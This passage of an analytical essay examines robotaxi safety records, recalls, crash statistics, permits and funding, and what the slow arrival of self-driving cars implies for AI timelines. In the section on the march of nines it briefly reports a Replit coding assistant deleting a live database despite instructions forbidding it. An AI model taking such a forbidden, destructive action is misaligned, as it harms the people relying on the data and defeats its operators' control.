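| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 8 weeks | violations continued |
| Freeway construction | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 11 weeks | cars entered another closure in November |
| Flooded fast roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (restriction only) | same day | software remedy still in development in May |

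Even the slowest repair in the table improved more than a thousand cars. But engineers have to write and test a repair before the company can copy it to the cars, and until then every car keeps the fault.

Suppose a fault causes one incident every million miles and takes eight weeks to correct after the first incident. A fleet that drives 400,000 miles a week will have its first incident after two and a half weeks on average, and about three more during the repair. A fleet ten times as large, roughly Waymo's size in February 2026, will have its first within two days on average, and about 32 more during the repair.

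Over a whole year, the larger fleet has only about a fifth fewer incidents per mile than the smaller one, because both take eight weeks to make the repair. If the repair took one week, the larger fleet would have nearly two thirds fewer. A company with many cars therefore gains a lot from faster repairs, or from restrictions like the one on flooded roads that protect people until the repair is done.

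Updating cars quickly has its own danger, as the school bus fault shows. Waymo installs updates gradually, presumably so that a new fault affects only some cars at first. This delays corrections, and it didn't keep the August release from reaching most of the fleet before the first known case.

### Whether more data would have helped

Missing data best explains the towed pickup and the Cruise collision. Both situations were so rare that a fleet of a few hundred cars could drive for years without meeting one. Waymo quickly fixed the pickup fault, which suggests that engineers may not need many real examples once they know what to look for.

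In most of the other driving failures, the company had the data or the car had detected the hazard. The cars had stopped for school buses before moving off, and the car at the flood had detected the water. At the freeway closures, some of the trouble came from giving too much weight to other hazards. Such failures are hard to correct because the aims compete. If engineers make a car more reluctant to pass a bus, they have to check that it will still move out of the way of an ambulance. A million more miles of ordinary driving would do little to help them balance these aims.

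Waymo argues that some problems appear only when a car drives without a human inside. This holds for the power cut and the Wuhan stoppage, since a safety driver could have driven the car through the intersection or off the ring road. A safety driver would probably also have kept the Cruise car from pulling over. The argument is weaker for school buses and closed lanes. If a safety driver had braked for a bus or steered away from the cones, engineers could have learned from the record of the takeover without exposing anyone to the fault.

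### What the incidents leave out

These cases attracted attention because they were alarming or led to recalls, so they can't show how often robotaxis fail. A failure rate also depends on how many times the cars handled the same situation correctly. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark traffic lights during the power cut, but not how many cars got stuck. There is no public figure for how many school buses its cars stopped for correctly.

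Incident counts also depend on monitoring. Austin's violations were discovered because the district had cameras on its buses and a reason to check them. A city without such cameras might have more violations but no record of them. In the January case, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, but their violations didn't lead to a national recall.

Even a collision may not reveal a fault in the software. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, and according to its summary, the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The collision alone does not show whether a careful human driver would have avoided the child.

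Waymo's fleet grew about sixfold between June 2024 and October 2026. If each car drove as far as before and failed as often per mile, incidents would have grown just as much, so the cluster of recalls in 2026 doesn't show that the cars were getting worse.

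## Safety statistics, permits and money

If the cars could drive well long before the public could ride in them, something other than learning, such as regulators or investors, must have caused the rest of the delay. To judge this, we need to know when the cars became good enough. For years, California's disengagement reports were the only public figures that seemed to show this.

### Disengagement reports

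From 2014, companies testing in California had to report their self-driving mileage and disengagements. Claims Journal (2020) called these figures the only standardised measure available to the American public, and reported that the companies had begun to question its value.

Waymo's test cars drove 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016 and 5,596 in 2017, according to The Robot Report. The rates in techyes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021* work out to about 30,000 miles in 2020 and 7,900 in 2021. By this measure, the cars barely improved in 2017 and became nearly four times worse in 2021. Yet Waymo began driverless trips in Phoenix in about 2017 and in San Francisco in 2022.

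Waymo attributed the 2021 result to the introduction of a new vehicle. Moving to harder streets can also reduce the average miles per disengagement, even when the software improves. Suppose a car disengages every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and every 4,000 downtown, and does 90 percent of its driving in the suburbs. It will average about 14,300 miles per disengagement. If engineers then halve both disengagement rates but move 90 percent of the driving downtown, the average falls to about 8,700.

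The reports also counted all disengagements equally, whatever their cause. Of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, 19 were caused by unwanted manoeuvres, 13 by hardware problems and one by a reckless road user.

The official reports also missed most driverless driving, because companies don't have to report disengagements under the permits that allow a full service. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) put the state's test mileage for the year to November 2024 at about 4.5 million, roughly half the previous year's total. Only 553,000 of those miles were driverless. During 2024, Waymo drove about 18.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to company figures reproduced in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The official reports therefore made the industry appear to shrink in the year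 that Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) warned against using the reports to compare companies, but people did so anyway. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that Nuro had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, after 103 in 210,544 miles the year before, and argued that this did not inspire confidence in the robotaxi Nuro was preparing with Uber and Lucid. Nuro's rate of disengagements per mile roughly tripled, which is a good reason to ask the company for an explanation, but Waymo's 2021 figures show that a rise can have an innocent cause.

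The department proposed instead to count events such as traffic violations, cars becoming stuck, and hard braking. Braking counts as hard if, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour, the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. A company can still lower its count by choosing easy streets, but the count no longer depends on how nervous its safety drivers are.

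### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crashes are a better measure, but Waymo had little crash data when it opened in Phoenix. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. This was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions. Severe collisions were too rare for such comparisons, so Waymo relied on its own judgement of its tests when it decided to open.

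Comparisons with human drivers are also easy to get wrong. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* found that test cars had an accident every 42,017 miles between 2014 and early 2017, while ordinary cars went about 500,000 miles between accidents. But California made the companies report any damage, and human drivers often don't report even serious damage. In 2017 Teoh and Kidd, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted only crashes serious enough to meet the police-reporting threshold and found that Google's cars crashed 64 percent less often than human drivers.

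Waymo's researchers have since developed a more careful comparison. For crashes in which anyone is hurt, it works roughly like this:

1. Count the Waymo cars in such crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA.
2. Divide by the driverless miles.
3. Count human-driven cars in such crashes from police records for the same counties, leaving out freeways, and divide by the miles people drove there.
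4. Raise the human figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates never reach the police.
5. Weight the human figure towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers both have to count the cars involved, rather than the crashes. If two human drivers go 100 miles each and then hit each other, each has had one crash in 100 miles. Dividing that single crash by their combined 200 miles would make them look twice as safe as they were.

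The first large study of this kind, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. Its main results, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), were 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Kusano's team extended the study to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. The largest reduction was at intersections, where there were 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

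By June 2026 the comparison covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82 percent rarer, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent rarer. Waymo's figures imply that its cars were in three of these most serious crashes, where human drivers would have been in about 58. With only three crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 85 to 99 percent.

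Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't rely on police records. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) describes how the company and the reinsurer Swiss Re analyzed liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. These claims are a rough measure of crashes that were the car's fault. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment, the reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent.

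### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo took part in all of those studies, so a separate study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS is especially useful. They started with 1,692 reports from all companies between July 2021 and December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

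Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage. More than half of human drivers' crashes in the area's police data involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes around San Francisco were never reported to the police. Injury crashes, shown per million miles in the table, should therefore give a fairer comparison.

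| Area | Human drivers, IIHS | Waymo, IIHS | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo, its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 0.31 | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 0.39 | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| All areas studied | 1.49 | 0.28 | 3.77 | 0.67 |

The overall reductions are almost identical, at 81 and 82 percent, but the human benchmarks for San Francisco differ more than fivefold. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes raises its benchmark by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice is better in principle, since those streets are more dangerous for anyone, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

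This matters most for absolute claims. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. At the rates IIHS found, Waymo would have prevented about 330 injury crashes over the same mileage. The two counts define an injury crash differently, so neither is simply wrong, but "unequivocal" is too strong for a figure that depends this much on the method.

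Teoh and colleagues also object that human averages include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo replies that comparing with the average shows how robotaxis affect the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Both are right. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should care about the average, while a sober person choosing between a robotaxi and driving their own car should want the comparison with careful drivers.

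The second objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 were empty. Nobody was injured in 81 percent of the crashes with empty cars, compared with 55 percent of those with occupied cars. Empty cars therefore make Waymo's injury figures look better, but they can't explain most of the reduction in injuries, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

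*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, for every company that reports to NHTSA. This comparison can't show whether robotaxis crash less. But if they have become much safer at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of the total, and the study finds a pattern consistent with this.

### Whether experience made the cars safer

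Waymo's driverless mileage grew 38-fold between the first of Kusano's studies and the latest figures, while the reduction in injury crashes went from 80 to 82 percent. If pooled fleet data steadily lowered the failure rate, the reduction would probably have grown more.

There are good reasons why the improvement didn't appear. Waymo moved into places that were harder to drive in over those years, so constant performance is an improvement. Its software also can't prevent many of the crashes that remain. Nearly half of the injury crashes in its latest count are front-to-rear, and in the IIHS data the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle crashes of this kind. The company also combines all its software versions in one figure, which hides any progress from one version to the next.

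In the IIHS figures, which separate the years, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But with only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, a fall of a third could easily be chance. The data are consistent with Waymo using its fleet's experience to drive in more places at about the same level of safety.

### Deaths

IIHS found no fatal crashes involving any company's Level 4 cars between July 2021 and December 2024. At the rate in its data, human drivers would have had only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles, so the absence of fatal crashes is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

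The first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in January 2025. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, reported that a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. Boing Boing (2025) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, which the company said was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist and fled. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo does not appear to have started any of the three crashes.

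Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately, and a rough calculation supports this. The human drivers in the IIHS data were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle involved, so they would be expected to have about six in 271 million miles. If the San Francisco and Tempe crashes were Waymo's only fatal ones in that mileage, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 6 percent chance of having two or fewer. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths.

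Good evidence that the cars had ordinary injury crashes less often than human drivers therefore dates from late 2023, about three years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix.

### Permits

States have treated robotaxis very differently. Arizona's governor invited companies to test there in 2015, and in 2018 explicitly allowed cars with nobody inside, without requiring a special permit for each stage. A 2017 Texas law allowed driverless cars that were insured and could obey traffic law, and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Texas did not pass a law requiring state authorisation until 2025.

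Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether a company may carry passengers and whether it may charge them. The state had no permit for driverless testing until April 2018.

Permits were probably not the main cause of the delay, because robotaxis were slow to arrive in Arizona and Texas even after the law allowed them. Waymo began driverless trips in Arizona before they would have been legal in California, but it took about three more years to open them to the public. Texas, a large market, is a clearer case. It allowed driverless cars from 2017, but no company was ready to offer the public driverless rides there until Cruise began in Austin at the end of 2022.

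Waymo had permission to test cars without a driver in California for more than three years before it did so in San Francisco. It received the state's first driverless testing permit in October 2018. According to techyes, it reported no driverless miles in California for 2021 because it had not yet begun that phase.

Regulation did cause some delay after that. Waymo began driverless trips in San Francisco in 2022, but the Public Utilities Commission postponed its vote twice and did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city until August 2023. Waymo then took another ten months to open the service to everyone. Even if California's rules caused the whole wait from 2022 to June 2024, which is unlikely, they would account for about two of the fifteen years.

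Regulators could also have slowed the industry indirectly. Companies knew that one bad crash could end their programme, so they were cautious even where the law was permissive. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days. Teoh and colleagues count this crash and the Cruise collision as the two that were enough to shut down entire programmes. Nobody can measure how much longer companies waited because they feared a crash, but better cars would have reduced that fear.

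California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after a collision in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The direct penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) mentions a fine from California regulators and a settlement of roughly $10 million with the injured woman.

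Besides the collision, Cruise's crash rate was a sign of trouble. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reported 15.5 crashes of all severities per million miles for human Uber drivers in San Francisco and 14.1 for driverless Waymos. Driverless Cruise cars had 58.6 during the pilot stage and 63.9 once they had a deployment permit. These rates come from a million miles or less for each company, and the two fleets may have driven on different streets at different hours, but a fourfold difference is hard to dismiss. California had let both companies carry passengers, so its permits had not kept Cruise out despite its much worse record.

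The suspension applied only in California. Cruise could legally have continued in Texas and Arizona, but it stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. In 2024 it resumed driving in Phoenix with people at the wheel.

### Cars without steering wheels

Federal rules concern the vehicle more than the driving. Many safety standards were written for cars with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. In 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash-protection standards to allow for cars without manual controls, but other standards were still an obstacle. A manufacturer can apply for an exemption, which the law has limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

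This did hold back some designs. GM asked for an exemption for the Origin, a Cruise shuttle with no steering wheel, but had not received one when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. The limit would also have seriously hindered a fleet of tens of thousands of such cars.

It can't explain the wait for the first services, however, because their cars had ordinary controls. Waymo opened in Phoenix with Chrysler minivans and in San Francisco with Jaguars, and Cruise used converted Chevrolet Bolts. By September 2026, Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so lacking one no longer kept a car out of service.

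### Money

If a company closes for lack of money, its technology should be on schedule, with an owner who can't pay to finish it. When slow technical progress is the cause, the owner should still be able to pay but no longer expect the result soon enough to be worth the cost.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. When Ford invested in 2017, it expected to bring Level 4 cars broadly to market by 2021. In 2022 it said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off and that it might not need to build the technology itself. It moved its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner. Argo had also run short of money because it failed to attract new investors, but Ford's explanation suggests that this happened because the technology was late.

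GM's withdrawal from Cruise in December 2024 is a more mixed case. By GM's adjusted figures, Cruise's operating losses were about $1.2 billion in 2021, $1.9 billion in 2022 and $2.7 billion in 2023. GM had put more than $10 billion into the company since 2016. It said it was leaving because of growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the business, and it expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM kept paying for Cruise for 14 months after the collision, so neither the permits nor a lack of money forced Cruise to close when it did. By then Waymo had opened to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles, while Cruise had no driverless service.

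Spending is also evidence that money was not the main limit in the early years. Google spent about $1.1 billion on its project between 2009 and 2015, according to evidence in its later lawsuit against Uber. Cruise lost more than that in 2021 alone. Its far larger budget helped it catch up with Waymo in San Francisco by 2022, but its service did not start much sooner than Waymo's and was no safer. With more money in 2010, Google could have bought more test cars and hired more engineers, but nobody had yet developed the learning methods that later made the recordings useful.

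Funding determined which companies could afford to wait. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, paid for the project alone for eleven years, until 2020. An independent company with the same technology and no product to sell would probably not have lasted that long. Waymo first took outside investment in 2020, when it raised about $3.2 billion. It raised another $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026.

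Waymo's cost per ride is hard to establish because Alphabet has reported Waymo's results together with those of other experimental businesses, but the latest funding round gives some idea of the scale. The $16 billion raised comes to about $1 million for each of the roughly 16,000 cars Waymo still needs to reach its target for the end of 2027. That is several times the likely cost of a car and its equipment, which leaves a large sum for depots, staff and further development.

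## What robotaxis are taken to show about AI timelines

Since neither permits nor money explains most of the wait for robotaxis, many writers treat it as evidence about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will be able to do most of the work that people do. The journalist Timothy B. Lee likened the mood of the AI industry to that of the self-driving industry in 2018 in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025). In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. More than eight years later, Waymo's fleet had fewer than 5,000 vehicles.

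Different writers stress different parts of the argument, but put together it runs roughly like this:

1. Driving software gave impressive demonstrations years before it was reliable enough for a public service.
2. Reliability came slowly, because each improvement took a lot of work and failures on the road were too dangerous to learn from freely.
3. The software also needed far more practice than a person does.
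4. Much other valuable work resembles driving in these ways.
5. Therefore AI will take many years to do that work, even after it has given impressive demonstrations.

Nobody disputes the demonstrations, but people disagree about why a reliable service took so long to follow them and how much other work is like driving.

Missed forecasts are weaker evidence of overoptimism than they look. In the 2023 essay *Self-driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that at 34 he would have given self-driving cars roughly a 30 percent chance of reaching ten cities by July 2023. Someone whose 30 percent forecasts come true 30 percent of the time still misses 70 percent of them, while an overoptimist whose 30 percent forecasts come true only 10 percent of the time misses 90 percent. One miss therefore raises the odds that a forecaster is this overoptimistic by a factor of only 0.9/0.7,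 or about 1.3. A miss is much stronger evidence against someone who was nearly certain.

### The march of nines

In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took Andrej Karpathy on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and Karpathy thought then that the technology was very close. He went on to lead Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and told Patel about the drive in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can.

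He calls what followed a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 percent has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. By his rough count, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Partly because of this experience, he expected AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, to need about a decade before they could work like an employee or intern.

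If each nine takes a time t, then going from one failure every a miles to one every b miles takes:

time = t × log₁₀(b/a)

At two or three nines in five years, t, the time per nine, is between 1.7 and 2.5 years. If Google's cars failed about once every 100 miles in 2010 and had to match American drivers, who average half a million miles between police-reported crashes, they needed a 5,000-fold improvement, or 3.7 nines. That would take six to nine years at this rate, compared with the ten years it took Waymo to open in Phoenix.

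The rule fits decently, but this is a weak test of it, because Karpathy proposed the rule when he already knew how long the wait had been, and many of a test car's failures would not have caused a crash. The pace has also varied. According to figures that Tesla drivers collected, the company's software gained nearly one nine of reliability on highways in about six months.

Even if each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, it can take ten or a hundred times as much data as the one before, because of diminishing returns. The march of nines is therefore an observation about how fast engineers have improved one kind of system, and other kinds needn't improve at the same rate.

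Many computer tasks also let an agent try again after a mistake, while a car that misjudges a gap in traffic can't. Suppose an agent gets a task right on 90 percent of attempts, independently each time, and an automatic check rejects every wrong answer. The chance that three attempts all fail is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so two extra attempts raise the success rate from 90 to 99.9 percent without any new engineering. But if the check accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, about one accepted answer in 900 will be wrong, however many attempts the agent makes. Engineers then have to improve the check instead of the agent.

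Retries help only if the agent sometimes gets the same task right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent an agent's results are by running each task several times. If a share p of the runs succeeds, the task scores (2p − 1)² for consistency. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of runs at every task scores 0.64. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, but retrying the tenth won't help.

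Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, scoring them on consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, and ability to predict their own failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved but overall reliability rose only slightly. This supports Karpathy's caution about agents that work without anyone checking them.

Karpathy also warned that software mistakes can do more harm than it seems, since one mistake in a live product can expose millions of people's personal data. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Software companies can limit the damage from many serious failures by keeping backups and making agents work on a copy, but no comparable safeguard exists for a pedestrian hit by a car.

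Coding agents soon improved faster than Karpathy expected, even though coding was the work he knew best. By February 2026 he was saying that agents had barely worked before December 2025 but had since become reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. In March, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reported how completely Karpathy's own work had changed. His forecast of a decade may still prove right, because it was for agents that could do a whole job, and coding is only part of one.

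### Learning from real use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the danger of practising in the real world. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building a product with it and getting people to adopt the product. They argue that methods can improve suddenly, but that products improve through real use, and that this is always slow when the work is dangerous.

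Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Each version of AlphaZero played better games, and the next version learned from them. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, in which a better car could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. The whole process took a few hours for AlphaZero and over two decades for the cars. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much larger each round could be than the one before.

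Safety explains part of why robotaxis took so long. Waymo's fleet barely grew for nearly four years after it opened in Phoenix, and a single collision led to the end of Cruise's driverless service. But safety can't account for the whole two decades, because until at least 2018 the software could learn little about driving decisions directly from recordings. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov told the investment firm a16z that the AI of 2007 to 2009 had nothing in common with today's. Two decades is therefore a poor estimate of how long a safety-limited learning loop normally takes, because it includes years when there was hardly any such loop.

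Patel raised a similar objection with Karpathy. He argued that much of the time went into basic perception and common sense, which large general models now supply. Putting AI to work in a new field might therefore resemble taking a finished robotaxi to another city, which Waymo now does within months. Karpathy doubted that general models supply so much without further work, because they are still fallible and have many gaps. Waymo's experience suggests that both are partly right. Its vision-language models help with foreign road signs after few or no local examples, but its cars have stopped for school buses and then driven past them.

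Simulation has also weakened the contrast with AlphaZero. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to work that is hard to simulate, and driving was certainly hard to simulate in 2009. By 2025, however, the Gigaflow policy could practise for a billion simulated miles in under ten days. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a central disagreement about AI's future over whether developers can make most of the progress in a laboratory or must keep going back to real use. For driving, it seems that much of the practice can happen in simulation, but that it is hard to find out there what the simulator has left out.

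In one respect, AI may improve more slowly at other work than it did at driving. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge inside organisations is unwritten, and that privacy concerns and regulations can stop them from sharing data. A robotaxi company can pool everything its cars record because it owns them, while a company that sells software to a thousand hospitals may have to learn from each one separately.

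### Twenty hours of practice

The third argument starts from how quickly people learn. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long pointed out that many people learn to drive fairly safely with about 20 hours of practice. In *Learning From Observation*, he estimated that imitation learning needs hundreds of thousands of hours to do the same and reinforcement learning needs millions, and concluded that AI researchers were "missing something big". He made the same comparison in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he made it again in February 2026, although AI could by then pass the bar exam and excel in mathematics olympiads.

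If AI does lack an ability that people have, AGI might be far away because nobody knows how to supply that ability. Or AGI might arrive quickly once somebody finds out how, because the new system could learn one job after another with little practice. The 2026 essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that people draw both conclusions, and argues that the gap comes mostly from an unfair comparison.

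A teenager starts driving lessons with about 16 years of experience of how objects move and how people behave. The essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked like what they were. People finished the original game in less than two minutes. With the main visual cues hidden, they took more than 20 and explored nearly at random. Much of what looks like fast learning is therefore knowledge people already had.

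In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel replies that the gap is still large even when those 16 years count as training. He puts it at a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000 for Waymo and Tesla.

How much more data self-driving systems use than a teenager depends on which data one counts. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's cars have driven 10 billion miles with FSD, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. But Tesla trains on only a small selection of that driving. Waymo's researchers used 447,000 hours in their study of scaling laws, less than five times the teenager's total. The goals also differ, since a teenager with twenty hours of practice is still a beginner, while robotaxi companies want their cars to cause far fewer injuries than the average driver does.

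The driving software may also need so much data partly because it is small. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that the computer in recent Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters. A human brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times as many, although a synapse and a parameter may not be equivalent. Large language models typically run on servers with about 70 times the car's memory and can take minutes to answer, while a car has to respond in a fraction of a second.

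Patel doubts that size is the explanation, and bases this on a scaling law for language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data. The other letters are constants. An infinitely large model would remove the term A/N^α, so the data term could grow by that amount without raising the loss. When the computing budget is divided well between model size and data, the two terms are of similar size, so B/D^β could roughly double. Patel calculates that this would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about ten. The algebra is sound, but it applies a formula for language models far beyond the sizes that anyone has measured, and driving models may follow different curves.

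Patel also notes that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as others although they take in much less sensory data. This is good evidence about general intelligence but not much evidence about driving, which depends on the visual experience that blind people lack.

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that comparing 30 hours of practice with all of Waymo's data is unfair. In a reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, he proposes a fairer test in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no existing program could learn to drive this way. He reasons that somebody would otherwise have done it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

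The essay replies that such a program might be too big for a car's computer. It gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing program, EfficientZero V2, could learn from about two years of varied real driving to drive as well as a person. Nobody has tested this, and the larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's in-car computer. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But it did very badly on several games that require long exploration, which is closer to the ability Byrnes thinks is missing.

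### One task that allows cheap failures and one that doesn't

How far this applies to other work depends on the task. Speeding up the code that trains a small language model, for example, is very unlike driving. Karpathy describes this task in a March 2026 interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, AutoResearch and the loopy era of AI*. Agents change the code, train a model with it and measure the loss. They might try 10,000 ideas, but other people need to check only the one that worked. A failed attempt wastes some computer time.

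Predicting which hospital patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is much more like driving. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so the tool could score well by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating.

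| Premise from robotaxis | Speeding up training code | Warning of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| A good demonstration is far from a usable product | Fails: one success is enough if a test can identify it | Holds: the tool did well in tests and badly in hospitals |
| Each further nine takes a lot of work | Applies to the test rather than the agent | Holds: a missed patient may not get a second chance |
| Dangerous failures limit practice | Fails: agents can fail thousands of times | Partly holds: the tool can run silently, but trials of its advice put patients at risk |
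| New places need new preparation | Mostly fails: others can copy the code | Holds: hospitals differ in their records and treatment |
| The system must be small and answer at once | Fails | Mostly fails: a hospital can use a large remote computer and wait minutes |

Most of the reasons for expecting a long wait also apply to the sepsis tool, but it does not have to work within the limits of a car's onboard computer, and it needs no new vehicles, chargers or depots. Its developers might therefore move faster than robotaxi companies did, but not nearly as fast as someone improving training code.

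Whether work done entirely on a computer can tolerate failure depends on whether someone can detect and undo the failure before it does harm. An agent that drafts a program for testing can make mistakes with little consequence, but when an agent transfers money or changes a hospital's live records, its mistakes may be impossible to undo in time.

### Whether driving was still a fair guide in 2026

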